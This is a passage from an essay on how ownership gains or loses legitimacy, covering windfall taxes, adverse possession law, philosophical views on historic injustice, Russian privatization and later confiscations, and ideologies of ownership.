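The levy was only partly successful as a settlement. The utilities as a group did not face another such levy for a quarter of a century. But pollsters have repeatedly found majorities in favour of renationalising the water companies, so the payment did not persuade people that private investors should own them.

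In 2022, energy companies made exceptional profits after Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union required its members to take at least 33 percent of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120 percent of their recent average, for 2022, 2023 or both. In May 2022, Britain put an extra 25 percent tax on North Sea oil and gas profits, which was due to end by December 2025. Successive governments raised it to 35 and then 38 percent and postponed its end to 2028, 2029 and then 2030. In 2025, the government announced that a permanent tax on revenue from exceptionally high prices would replace it.

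The difference probably lies in the grievance, since a company can be sold too cheaply only once, but energy prices can jump again at any time. A government that has taxed one windfall will find it hard to promise to leave the next one alone, particularly when the owners cannot move an oil field abroad.

A rule that everyone knows in advance avoids some of this trouble. The extra levy brought the total tax rate on British oil companies to 78 percent. Norway has taxed its oil companies at the same total rate for decades, so they know the rate when they decide to invest and can treat the state's share as part of the convention about who owns what.

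### Fortunes from artificial intelligence

In the model of Alesina and Angeletos, full automation would gradually remove the main reason to tolerate wealth. If machines do all the work, differences in human effort no longer produce differences in income, so F shrinks while inheritance and luck remain. Trammell expects almost everything to end up with those who are richest when the transition happens, or with their heirs. He also points out that large investors can buy shares in private AI companies, which ordinary savers cannot do directly. People may see this as the kind of privilege they already resent.

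Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly predicts that voters who oppose wealth taxes while capitalism is needed for growth may be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". It describes government intervention as fairly likely, but this depends on voters still controlling their governments.

Founders may keep more sympathy than heirs. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) summarises experiments in which more than 7,000 American spectators could redistribute money from the winner of a contest to the runner-up. About a third redistributed nothing, and winners kept about two-thirds of the money on average. Spectators were more willing to accept the inequality when it reflected performance, even if the winner was ahead by the smallest possible margin. A founder whose company narrowly beats its rivals might therefore seem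 to deserve an enormous fortune, though findings from these contests may not extend to billions of dollars.

If Scheve and Stasavage are right, critics of AI fortunes will do better to demand compensation than to complain about inequality. Workers who lose their jobs could demand it, and so could writers whose books AI companies used as training data without paying for them.

Companies could also agree beforehand to share their gains, though announcing such a rule helps only if the people it restricts cannot later change it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, originally limited its early investors to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit was to go to its non-profit parent. Astral Codex Ten considered this about as responsible as an AI company could be, and criticised the plan to abandon it. OpenAI abandoned the limit in October 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent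 instead.

### Taxing owners without denying that they own

People can support higher taxes on the rich and still respect their property. When the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults in early 2025 about tax rates on household income over $400,000, 58 percent wanted them raised. The question was about how much owners should contribute, and someone who favors higher rates can still think it would be theft to drive off in a rich man's car.

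People can think a fortune undeserved and still respect it. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that people globally believe luck does more than merit to create inequality. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (2022), by the same researchers, reports a strong belief across 60 countries that the rich are richer because they have been more selfish. Yet most rich people keep most of what they have. Many Russians take the more radical position that those who acquired state companies in the 1990s have no rightful title to them.

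Pollsters studying AI fortunes would therefore need to ask separately whether the owners deserve their money, whether the government should tax it, and whether it would be wrong to take all of it. A single question about "making AI companies pay their share" would mix these three issues together.

A large enough tax can have the same effect as confiscation. Suppose a fortune earns 3 percent a year and the government takes 5 percent of the total at the end of each year. Even if the owner spends nothing, the fortune shrinks each year to 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.9785 of its previous size, so half is gone after about 32 years. With a 2 percent tax, it would still grow slowly.

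Foreign owners can face such taxes even when no one disputes their ownership. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors, including state funds, from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies. Congress removed that provision before the bill became law.

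## How long possession turns into ownership

People who think an owner did nothing to deserve his property may still come to accept his ownership if it lasts long enough. Many legal systems apply a similar idea to land that the holder had no right to take. Under prescription, long possession gives the holder rightful title. Adverse possession is the form of prescription used in the common law of England, the United States and some other countries. Both can give title even to a person who knew all along that the land belonged to somebody else.

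### What a squatter has to prove

To claim ownership, a squatter in England must have physical control of the land, intend to possess it, and lack the owner's consent, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4*. He has control if he alone treats the land as an owner living there would. Fencing open ground is strong evidence of control, but crossing the land to get somewhere else is not enough. He must intend to keep everyone else out, including the owner, as far as the law allows, but he need not believe that he owns the land or want to own it. If he has the owner's permission to be there, he cannot gain ownership this way, however long he stays.

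Other countries care more about what the possessor believed. The table gives the usual number of years for privately owned land.

| Place | Possessor who thinks the land is his | Possessor who knows it is not |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10, with a deed that looked valid | 30 |
| Spain | 10 with such a deed, or 20 if the owner lives abroad | 30 |
| Norway | 20 | Normally impossible |
| New York | 10 | Normally impossible since 2008 |
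| California | 5, if he pays the property tax | 5, if he pays the property tax |
| England, unregistered land | 12 | 12 |

Governments give their own land more protection. A squatter needs 60 years to acquire the English Crown's foreshore and normally cannot acquire American federal land at all. English law also protects some owners who cannot defend themselves. A squatter cannot apply for registered land while its owner is mentally unable to deal with the application or is detained in enemy territory.

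### The Grahams' field

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pye v United Kingdom* (2007) describes how Pye, a pair of related companies, lost 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire. Its neighbours, the Grahams, grazed the land under an agreement that ended on 31 December 1983. Pye refused to renew the agreement because it hoped for permission to build and thought grazing might hurt its chances. It told the Grahams to leave, but they stayed. In 1984 Pye sold them the standing grass for £1,100, then ignored their letters requesting another agreement. The Grahams farmed the land without permission until 1999, and would happily have paid if Pye had asked.

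Under the English law applied in *Pye v Graham*, an owner who let twelve years of adverse possession pass could no longer sue to recover his land. If the land was registered, he then held it in trust for the squatter. The High Court found for the Grahams in 2000, the Court of Appeal found for Pye in 2001, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the Grahams in 2002.

Several of the judges disliked this result. Mr Justice Neuberger, who had ruled for the Grahams in the High Court, called it "illogical and disproportionate", since anyone could have looked up the owner in the register. Lord Bingham thought the Grahams had behaved honourably but found it hard to see why they should get the land without paying for it. Pye put its loss at more than £10 million. The government estimated that the land was worth £785,000 in 1996, when the twelve years ran out, and £2.5 million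 in 2002.

Pye then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Britain had violated its right to property. A panel agreed by four votes to three in 2005, but the court's Grand Chamber reversed this in 2007 by ten votes to seven. The majority classed the loss as a "control of use" of land rather than a deprivation, which would normally have required compensation. They also noted that Pye could have saved its land with very little effort, and that time limits must apply however large the claim. Five of the dissenters replied that nobody had been obliged to warn Pye, so an owner could lose valuable land through an oversight.

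Pye also argued that most other European countries require good faith and much more than twelve years of possession, while the British government said there was no European norm. The court found no clear pattern in the length of the periods.

### A register instead of a fence

By then Parliament had changed the rule for registered land. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, which took effect in October 2003, possession alone no longer ends a registered owner's title, however long it lasts. A squatter can apply to HM Land Registry to be registered as owner after ten years, but the registry notifies the current owner. If the owner objects, he normally keeps the land and has two years to remove the squatter. If he does nothing in that time, the squatter can apply again and will usually get the land.

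The squatter can win despite the owner's objection under three exceptions. The first applies when the owner's conduct makes it unconscionable for him to insist on his title. The second is for squatters who have a separate right to the land. The third is for a neighbour who reasonably but wrongly believed that a strip along the boundary was his.

In the UK Supreme Court case *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)*, a couple, the Ridleys, had stopped reasonably believing that the land was theirs about 21 months before they applied to be registered as its owners. They still won. 39 Essex Chambers' *Adverse possession and the period of reasonable belief* (2025) explains that the court accepted any ten years of reasonable belief during the possession, even if the belief ended before the application.

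Fox O'Mahony and Cobb, in *Taxonomies of Squatting*, argue that the 2002 Act and the Strasbourg judgment rest on a wholly negative moral view of squatting that lawyers now take for granted. The change also replaced the convention of looking at who occupied a field with one of looking at whose name is in the register. The new convention suits an owner like Norway, as long as the people who keep its share records stay honest.

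### Can a thief just wait?

Suppose the neighbour with the cart and three sons fences off the old man's field, knowing whose it is, and farms it for twelve years. Lawyers and philosophers have offered several reasons for letting long possession make up for a bad title, but most of them give the neighbour's claim little support.

One reason is that evidence gets lost. Witnesses die and deeds burn, so a time limit protects honest owners from old claims that they can no longer disprove. The neighbour benefits only if the evidence against him has disappeared too and a court can't tell him from an honest owner. If the old man's name is still in a register, this argument doesn't help the neighbour. England's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, accepted this in 1998. It thought the need to simplify checks on title was a very strong reason for adverse possession of unregistered land, but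 not for registered land.

People also rely on the way things look. The Law Commission gave the examples of a man who spends money on land he wrongly thinks is his, and farmers who swap fields on a handshake and never register the change. *Who Needs Adverse Possession?* criticises the usual philosophical justifications for focusing on one very specific case, the squatter, and these examples show how different other cases can be. The neighbour made no mistake, so he cannot appeal to reliance himself, but somebody who later buys the field from him in good faith can.

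The British government argued in Strasbourg that land is scarce and that a time limit encourages owners to use it. The neighbour can use this argument because he farms the field, but it would have justified him just as well on the first day. Five of the dissenting judges replied that the state should compulsorily buy idle land at a fair price, and Judge Loucaides suggested taxes or incentives to get owners to use it.

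The argument that a careless owner has less reason to complain is fairly good against a property company that doesn't answer its letters, but bad against an old man who kept quiet because he was afraid of the three sons.

Hume thought that letting present holders keep what they have was a useful rule only when a society first forms. If people kept the rule afterwards, nobody would ever have to give anything back, even a thief. First possession has a different weakness, because it makes less of an impression on people as it recedes into the past, while long possession makes more of one. Since time changes nothing in the thing itself, Hume concluded that ownership through long possession comes from people's feelings. On this view, a neighbour who took a field may become its owner if the village forgets how he got it, which a land register makes less likely.

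The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes also based prescription on feelings, but on the possessor's. He told law students in 1897 that a thing a man has long enjoyed as his own takes root in him, and that he will resent and resist its removal however he came by it. Holmes thought the law could have no better justification. This justification easily covers the neighbour, because a thief can become as attached to a field as anyone else.

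The legal scholar Jeffrey Stake connected Holmes's image with loss aversion. Suppose losses weigh twice as much as equal gains, and gaining the field is worth 100 to either man. On the day of the theft, the old man feels a loss of 200, while the neighbour would forgo only a gain of 100 if a court sent him home. Twelve years later, the old man may have got used to having no field, so its return would be a gain of 100 to him. The neighbour would now feel a loss of 200 if he had to give it up, so leaving it with him causes less pain in total.

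This argument depends on the old man getting used to it, which he may never do. The evidence is also disputed. Klass and Zeiler, in *Against Endowment Theory*, argue that legal scholars should stop relying on the endowment effect, which the mug experiments seemed to show. Companies like Pye presumably don't grow attached to land they hold for development. Stake himself thought the case for adverse possession was useful but not overwhelming.

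So the thief mostly benefits from a rule that exists for other people. To exclude him, courts would have to work out what a possessor believed decades ago, and English judges don't try when the land is unregistered. English law is stricter about stolen goods. The thief himself never gains title, however long he keeps them, but someone who buys them in good faith gets a secure title after six years.

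### Nozick, Waldron and stolen land

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they acquired justly, either from nature or by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. On this view, the passing of time does not make a holding just, and a stolen field is still stolen after ten honest sales. Nozick's principle of rectification calls for estimating what would have happened without the injustice and moving holdings towards that result.

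He admitted that he did not know how far back such corrections should go. He suggested that where the history is unknown, a society might roughly correct for past injustice by improving the position of its poorest members, who are more likely than others to be victims of it or their descendants. This is an awkward result for a philosopher famous for defending owners against the state, because very few titles to land have a history free of injustice.

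Jeremy Waldron attacked rectification in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). If settlers had not taken a tribe's land, the tribe might have kept it, sold it, or lost it in a foolish bargain. Waldron doubted that anyone could say what the tribe would have chosen, or that a guess should decide who owns the land today.

Waldron's main argument is that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice. In his example, several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own water hole. One group starts using another's water without permission, which is unjust because it has enough of its own. Then a drought dries up every hole except the victims'. Justice now requires the victims to share their water, so the intruders may go on drinking, although they were wrong to start. The passage of time alone would not have made this use just. The argument protects present owners only if what they hold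 is a fair share now, which many large landowners would find hard to show.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that changed circumstances may reduce what the victims can claim without abolishing the claim. In the example, the intruders get a share of the water but not ownership of the hole. By the same reasoning, a dispossessed people could still be entitled to a fair share of the particular land that settlers took from it. The philosopher Janna Thompson stressed that nations outlive their members and make treaties on the understanding that later generations will keep them. Critics also worry about incentives, because a government can create the changed circumstances itself by bringing in enough settlers.

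Waldron accepted that a people's claim to land fades less when the land is central to their identity. The Sioux have acted on something like this view. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. With interest, the sum has since passed $1 billion.

American courts have often counted long delay against tribes claiming rights to land they once held. In the 1990s the Oneida Indian Nation bought back parts of its old reservation in New York, which others had owned since 1807, and claimed that the land was exempt from local taxes. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2005, partly because the Oneidas had waited so long and other people had built their lives around the existing arrangement. An appeals court soon used the same reasoning to overturn an award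 of about $248 million to the Cayuga Nation for land that New York State had acquired from it around 1800.

The analogy with Pye is poor because Pye could have stopped the limitation period from running by asking for rent, while Native Americans faced governments that had taken their land and courts that were often closed to them. An owner's silence is some evidence of consent or indifference if he could have objected safely, but otherwise it is mainly evidence of his weakness.

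### Time outside the courtroom

A claimant too weak to retake his land can at least keep objecting. When the Rio Grande moved south in the 1860s, a piece of Mexico called the Chamizal ended up on the Texan side. The United States later claimed it by prescription. In 1911 an international commission rejected that claim because Mexico had repeatedly protested, and it did not blame Mexico for choosing diplomatic letters over force. The United States refused to accept the ruling, which would have divided the tract, but agreed to return most of the Chamizal in 1963. Mexico could not have forced the return, but President Kennedy wanted better relations with Latin America during the Cold War, and keeping the land had probably become more damaging diplomatically, even though Americans had held it for a century.

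Claims to art that the Nazis looted also grew stronger with time. In 1998, 44 governments endorsed principles calling for just and fair solutions for the pre-war owners and their heirs, even though many legal time limits had run out long before. By contrast, hardly anyone in England demands land because William the Conqueror's followers took it from an ancestor. The descendants of Normans and Saxons intermarried, and nobody could now work out who lost what. Long possession seems to become legitimate more easily when no identifiable group remembers the loss.

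Experiments give only indirect evidence. Scott Eidelman and his colleagues found that people thought better of things that had supposedly existed for longer. For example, they rated acupuncture more favourably when they read that it was 2,000 years old rather than 250. If this extends to property, old holdings may seem right simply because they are old. Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein found that people valued an object more the longer they had owned it, which supports Holmes. But people who had lost an object also valued it more if they had owned it for longer, so the old man who farmed his field for forty years may miss it more than Stake's argument assumes.

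None of these studies directly tested whether bystanders think a thief's claim improves after ten years, or after fifty. Researchers could do so by describing the same theft to different people and varying only how long ago it happened and whether the thief still has the stolen item, has sold it or has left it to his daughter. The law usually favours an honest buyer over an heir, because the buyer paid. Most people would plausibly agree, but there is little evidence that they do.

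People may not accept a title as legitimate even when a court can no longer overturn it. Many Russians still reject the ownership claims of those who acquired state companies in the 1990s, although the ordinary time limits for challenging those sales ran out long ago.

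## Ownership that most people reject: post-Soviet privatization

Russia privatized most of its industry in about four years. When the reformer Anatoly Chubais took charge of the state property committee in October 1991, he had no privatization programme to carry out, as Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny recall in *Privatizing Russia* (1993). Eighteen months after mass privatization began, over 12,000 medium and large companies had gone through auctions, and privatized companies employed more than 60 percent of industrial workers, according to The Moscow Times' *Praise for the Voucher*.

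### Vouchers

On paper the state owned the factories, but managers ran them and workers could stop production. Shleifer and Vishny (1994) pointed out that debates about how to sell state companies assume that the government is the seller, which workers in Poland had disputed. Chubais's team let each company's workers and managers take their shares first. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* describes the two most popular plans. Workers and managers could get 25 percent of the company for free, or buy 51 percent for 1.7 times its book value, which inflation had made very low.

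The government also gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell their vouchers, put them into an investment fund, or bid them for shares at auctions. According to the World Bank (1995), the auctions ran from October 1992 to June 1994. A company usually offered 29 percent of its shares this way. In the simplest kind of auction, bidders divided the shares in proportion to their vouchers. If a company offered 290,000 shares, each voucher bought 29 shares when people bid 10,000 vouchers, but 290 shares when they bid only 1,000. Managers who wanted to buy shares cheaply therefore had a reason to keep outsiders away.

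Managers of the big state companies ended up with about a fifth of the shares, employees with about 40 percent, and bidders at the voucher auctions with only 22 percent, according to *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), written by an adviser to the programme. As under the possessor rule, those who already held the factories did best. A teacher or pensioner had only a voucher, and many people sold theirs for very little.

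### Loans for shares

By 1995 the government badly needed money, but parliament had forbidden it to privatize stakes in oil companies. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) describes how the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed to get round this ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government did not repay a loan by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies and never repaid it, and the lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves.

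Businessmen were supposed to compete for the right to lend, but there was little competition. The first auction, for 40 percent of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day. The company's own pension fund won. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* reported that the last auction went much like the earlier ones. Two linked bidders offered slightly more than the minimum, and the organisers rejected a rival bid on a technicality.

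The banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group lent $159 million against 45 percent of the oil company Yukos. When the group sold the stake to itself, the state's total receipts rose to just $159.8 million. The stake was worth about $290 million on the stock market in October 1995, so the group got it for 45 percent less than the market price. In 2003 the whole company was worth $32.8 billion. A 45 percent stake was then worth

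0.45 × 32.8 = $14.8 billion,

or about 92 times what the state had received.

### Treisman's defence of the deals

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks critics were wrong about most of the rest. Governments in ten other emerging markets sold shares for an average of 34 percent less than they fetched after the first day of trading, so the discount on Yukos was not extraordinary. Norilsk Nickel and Sibneft, which also went to tycoons, sold at discounts of only 13 and 16 percent. The buyers also took a large risk, because many people expected the Communists to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. At the end of 1999, all of Yukos was worth only $235 million, and anyone who bought its shares then got an even better bargain than Khodorkovsky had.

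The biggest discounts went to Soviet-era managers. Those who ran LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got shares for $542 million less than their market value, while the tycoons who bought Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel saved a total of $185 million. The tycoons also turned out to be good owners. Between 1999 and 2003, the oil companies they bought raised output by 62 percent, compared with 15 percent at state-owned ones.

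His argument about prices is less convincing. An ordinary discount attracts buyers to a large sale, but these discounts went to people who had helped to run the auctions and keep others out. Treisman himself reports that disqualified bidders more than once tore open their envelopes to reveal offers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher. Some of these bidders may not have had the cash, but an honest auction would probably have raised more. The figures on output are stronger evidence that the sales were good for the economy, but they do not show that the buyers were entitled to the companies, which many Russians doubted.

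### What 28,000 people wanted

In 2006, interviewers asked 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries what should happen to most privatized companies. Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2007) analysed the answers in *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* The table shows the percentage of people who chose each answer.

| What should happen to the companies | All 28 countries | Russia | Hungary | Estonia |
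|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state should take them back and keep them | 29.0 | 36.7 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| The state should take them back and sell them again more transparently | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| The owners should keep them if they pay what they are worth | 34.8 | 31.5 | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| The owners should keep them with no change | 19.4 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 44.4 |

About four in five people, in Russia as elsewhere, wanted privatization revised in some way. But 71 percent of all respondents, and 63 percent of Russians, chose an answer that would leave the companies in private hands.

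A simpler question can miss the difference between people who want the state to keep the companies and people who want it to resell them. In another survey that year, 52 percent of Russians agreed that the majority of private assets should be nationalized. Almost the same share, 50 percent, chose one of the first two answers in the table, but about a quarter of that group wanted the state to sell the companies again.

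Denisova and colleagues wanted to know whether people disliked private ownership or only the way these owners had acquired their companies. They inferred that people who wanted the companies resold, or wanted the owners to pay for them, accepted private ownership but thought privatization had been unfair. They inferred that people who wanted the state to keep the companies preferred state property. These people might or might not also have thought privatization unfair, and the researchers assumed that both were equally likely.

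They then estimated how each personal characteristic changed the probability of each answer. For each characteristic, the changes must add up to zero, apart from rounding, because everyone gives exactly one answer. Two examples, in percentage points, illustrate the method.

| Characteristic | State keeps them | New sale | Owners pay | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years working for the state since 1989 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
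| Owning a home | −3.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.1 |

Long-serving state employees were not significantly more likely to want state ownership. They were mainly less likely to choose "no change" and more likely to choose "owners pay", so the researchers concluded that these people objected to unfairness. Home owners were less likely to want state ownership, but did not clearly lean towards either view of fairness. Older and less skilled people leaned towards state property, probably because they expected to do better under it. People whose wages had been cut or who had had to sell belongings were more likely to think privatization unfair.

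The method probably understates the sense of unfairness, because respondents could give only one answer even if they both wanted state ownership and thought the auctions were crooked. It is also unclear what people meant by asking owners to pay. *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues 2009), a later version of the study, counted this answer as support for the current owners, since people who gave it might just have wanted higher taxes. By that count, 46.7 percent wanted revision rather than four-fifths.

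A one-off payment like Britain's levy on privatized utilities might have satisfied many of these people. Vladimir Putin suggested a similar payment while running for president in 2012, but his government never introduced it.

### Taking companies from unpopular owners

Denisova and colleagues argue that political elites in Russia and Ukraine exploited public anger over privatization to take companies for themselves or give them to their supporters. The new owners were no more legitimate than the old ones, so the next government had the same excuse to transfer the companies again. Denisova and colleagues also expected insecure owners to invest less. This is plausible, but Yukos invested $1.1 billion in producing oil in the first ten months of 2003, more than any other Russian oil company.

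Public anger can also lead to a fairer sale. In 2004 Ukraine sold the steelmaker Kryvorizhstal for about $800 million to a group that included the president's son-in-law. After mass protests brought the opposition to power, the new government cancelled the sale and resold the company on live television in 2005 for $4.8 billion. People who chose the second answer in the survey wanted roughly this.

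The Russian state treated Yukos differently. Police arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003. The authorities then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties, and in December 2004 they auctioned the company's main production unit. An unknown firm bought it for $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left.

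Putin may have been acting on a popular grievance. Most Russians thought the tycoons had got their companies unfairly, and the arrest came six weeks before a parliamentary election in which parties hostile to the tycoons did well.

But Putin also had his own reasons. In 2000 he had reportedly told the tycoons that he would leave their companies alone if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky later financed opposition parties and, at a televised meeting, complained to Putin about official corruption. His wealth also made him an unusually tempting target. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) put it at $24.4 billion, about twice that of Roman Abramovich, who controlled Sibneft. Treisman thinks the success of the tycoons' companies attracted businessmen from the security services around Putin.

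The second explanation fits better. Sibneft had also changed hands through loans for shares, but in 2005 state-controlled Gazprom paid Abramovich's side about $13 billion for it. If public anger about the auctions had decided who lost his company, Abramovich should have been in as much danger as Khodorkovsky. The state also broke up Yukos over taxes and did not try to reverse the 1995 auction.

International courts and arbitrators reached different conclusions about Russia's motive in the Yukos tax case. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had imposed some penalties unlawfully and collected the debt far too harshly, but that Yukos had not proved the state was using the case as a pretext to destroy it. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, and awarded its majority shareholders about $50 billion.

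Public anger still made the seizure easier. The arrest frightened foreign investors, so the outside cost O in the inequality R + O + I > G was not zero. But few Russians were likely to protest on behalf of a man they thought had got his company unfairly. No one can know whether Putin would have spared a popular owner who had financed the same parties.

### The seizures since 2022

Many other tycoons kept their companies for nearly two decades after Khodorkovsky's arrest. Seizures became common only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Insider's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о 10-летнем сроке давности* describes how the state first took foreign companies' assets, then prosecutors began suing Russian businessmen too. In June 2025 a court nationalized Moscow's Domodedovo airport, which its rival Sheremetyevo later bought. Digi24's *Rusia a confiscat de la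 privați aproape o mie de miliarde* cites the head of Russia's state property agency as saying that more than 800 companies had passed to the state in recent years, and puts the total value at over 7.6 trillion roubles, or roughly $100 billion.

More than 90 percent of the confiscated assets have gone to state corporations or people close to Putin, according to figures in UA.News' *In Russia, confiscations accounted for 40% of M&A value in 2026*. This is very unlikely to be what people wanted when they asked for a more transparent sale in 2006.

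Time limits on legal claims should have protected many of these owners, since the state had sold their companies 15 to 30 years earlier. But Russia's economy ministry acknowledged that courts were not applying the limits in such cases. On 31 October 2024, the Constitutional Court ruled that time limits do not apply when the state confiscates property over breaches of anti-corruption rules. Lidings' *Statute of Limitations for Challenging Privatization Limited to Ten Years* notes that the court explicitly excluded disputes over privatization procedures from this ruling.

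In February 2026 the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, proposed a law to limit how long the state can challenge privatizations. Interfax (2026) reported that he quoted Putin as saying it would be "an even worse solution" to start taking everything back. Putin signed the law on 10 June. The state now has three years to sue after discovering that a privatization broke the rules, and courts must reject any claim brought more than ten years after the property left state ownership. Owners also benefit in cases that were already under way, as long as the judgment was not yet final.

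The law has large exceptions. KKMP's *Amendments Setting Time Limits for Deprivatization* lists corruption, extremism, terrorism, foreign investment in strategic companies, and the return of church property. One of the firm's lawyers also noted that the Civil Code already contained a ten-year limit, which the law essentially repeats.

The government's reasons for the law were largely strategic. Its explanatory note, quoted in Interfax's *Закон о 10-летнем сроке давности по делам о приватизации принят Госдумой*, describes the law as a signal to people who had invested in their companies for years, even if the original sale had broken some rules. A deputy minister added that a stronger economy would help pay for defence, according to SIA's *Госдума в первом чтении приняла закон о 10-летнем сроке давности*. This is much like the reasoning of Olson's settled bandit. The chairman of the parliamentary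 committee on legislation gave a reason with wider appeal in Vedomosti's *Крашенинников пояснил суть закона о сроке давности исков о приватизации* (2026), saying that the law protected tens of millions of homeowners. Many Russians had acquired their flats through privatization, so they too had reason to want old sales left alone.

The day after Putin signed the law, the Interior Ministry announced that the state had confiscated assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion) linked to the jailed billionaire Vadim Moshkovich. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) described this as apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave. Moshkovich, a former senator who founded the farming company Rusagro, faced charges of fraud and bribery. The new time limit would not protect an owner from a corruption suit.

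Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm NSP, which found fewer seizures based on flawed privatizations and more based on corruption. By NSP's count, courts considered 13 corruption suits in 2024, 45 in 2025 and 54 in the first eight months of 2026. So the law mainly protects owners against claims over flawed privatizations, which prosecutors were already bringing less often.

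Estimates conflict on whether seizures are slowing. NSP estimated that the state seized 980 billion roubles' worth of assets in the first eight months of 2026, down from about 2 trillion a year earlier. One of its partners attributed the fall to the state having already taken so many large companies. But Denar's *Путин со ФСБ ја контролира елитата, за шест месеци им одзеде имот* cites a count by the Russian outlet RBC in which seizures rose from $3.95 billion in the first half of 2025 to $10.1 billion in the first half of 2026.

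The war explains the timing of the seizures better than resentment of the tycoons, which was already decades old. The war gave the state more to gain from seizing property, since it needed money and had allies to reward. The state also had less foreign investment to lose, because many foreign investors had already left. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in NV's *No one is safe* (2026), found that even loyalty to the Kremlin no longer protects owners.

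### Why Hungarian owners were safer

Hungary's privatization was relatively uncontroversial, but Treisman points out that it was even less popular than Russia's. Only 13.3 percent of Hungarians wanted to leave the owners alone, yet the country has had no comparable wave of confiscations. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government did take over most private pension savings and impose special taxes on banks and other companies, but most of those who had bought state factories kept them or received payment for them.

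Hungarians' anger may have been milder. More than half wanted the owners to pay and keep their companies, and only 35 percent wanted the state to take the companies back, compared with 50 percent of Russians. But that was still enough support for a government that wanted an excuse to take them.

Hungary's sale of many of its large companies to foreign firms for cash probably mattered more. Many voters disliked the owners, but a German or American owner whose factory was confiscated could turn to its own government or to international arbitrators. After Hungary joined the European Union in 2004, a government that confiscated factories would also have risked trouble with the EU's courts and the country's main trading partners.

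Hungary's rulers also had less to gain from taking over businesses. An oil field still produces oil after a state company takes it over, but a factory making parts for a foreign carmaker may be worth little without the carmaker's designs and orders.

In Estonia, 44 percent wanted no change, and owners have been secure. This looks like better evidence that public acceptance protects owners, but Estonia also had independent courts and joined the EU in 2004, so it is hard to tell how much acceptance contributed. Belarus had the most support for leaving owners alone, at 46.7 percent. It had privatized little, and its president, Alexander Lukashenko, could still take a company whose owner displeased him.

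## Ideologies of ownership and the fate of landed aristocracies

Khodorkovsky had owned Yukos for only eight years when police arrested him, and few Russians had ever heard a good reason why he should own it. The landed nobles of Europe and the samurai of Japan started from a stronger position, because their families had held wealth for centuries and priests and lawyers had long explained why they deserved it. Many of them still lost much of that wealth between 1789 and 1945, some within a few years and others over several generations.

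### What an ideology is worth to an owner

Douglass North and Weingast traced the English Crown's good credit to Parliament's power to punish it, but North thought such bargains were only part of the explanation. In *Ideology and Political/Economic Institutions*, North (1988) defines ideology as people's perceptions of how the world is and how it ought to be, which affect whether they think its rules are fair. He proposes measuring its strength by how much people will give up rather than free-ride, which means enjoying a rule's benefits while leaving others to follow it.

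Suppose a farm labourer could take two shillings' worth of grain unnoticed, and leaves it only because he thinks the landlord has a right to it. Then his I in the inequality R + O + I > G is at least two shillings. North adds that such beliefs matter more when enforcement is expensive. A landlord who could watch every sack of grain for free would have little need for his labourers to believe in his right to it.

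An ideology can also hurt owners. People who think the rules are unjust may take risks to change them, even though each could leave that to others. North argues that politicians, employers and union leaders would not spend so much on persuading people that arrangements are fair or unfair if this had no effect. This is weak evidence, because they may be wrong about the effect.

### From three orders to sacred property

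In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), the economist Thomas Piketty argues that every unequal society has ideas that justify its inequality. Many older societies had three orders: clergy, warriors and workers. The clergy and warriors were a small minority but had most of the wealth, the honours and the power to govern. They claimed to earn this by praying and fighting for everyone else.

Piketty thinks a different creed replaced this one once centralised states could keep order and protect property themselves. He calls it proprietarianism, which he defines as "a political ideology based on the absolute defense of private property". Under it, anyone can in principle become an owner, and owners owe nobody a service in return.

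Under the earlier creed, a knight holds land because he fights, so his claim weakens once others do the fighting. The later creed protects a landowner even if he is idle, because his claim does not depend on service.

In *Beyond property or beyond Piketty?*, the economist Reddy (2021) doubts that Piketty has explained much. Older accounts already described how growing trade created a demand for freer contracts and new property law, and Reddy thinks Piketty's new labels may obscure what drove the change. If he is right, the ideology of ownership was largely a result of economic change. Piketty would reply that ideas matter most in moments of crisis, when a society could still go in several directions.

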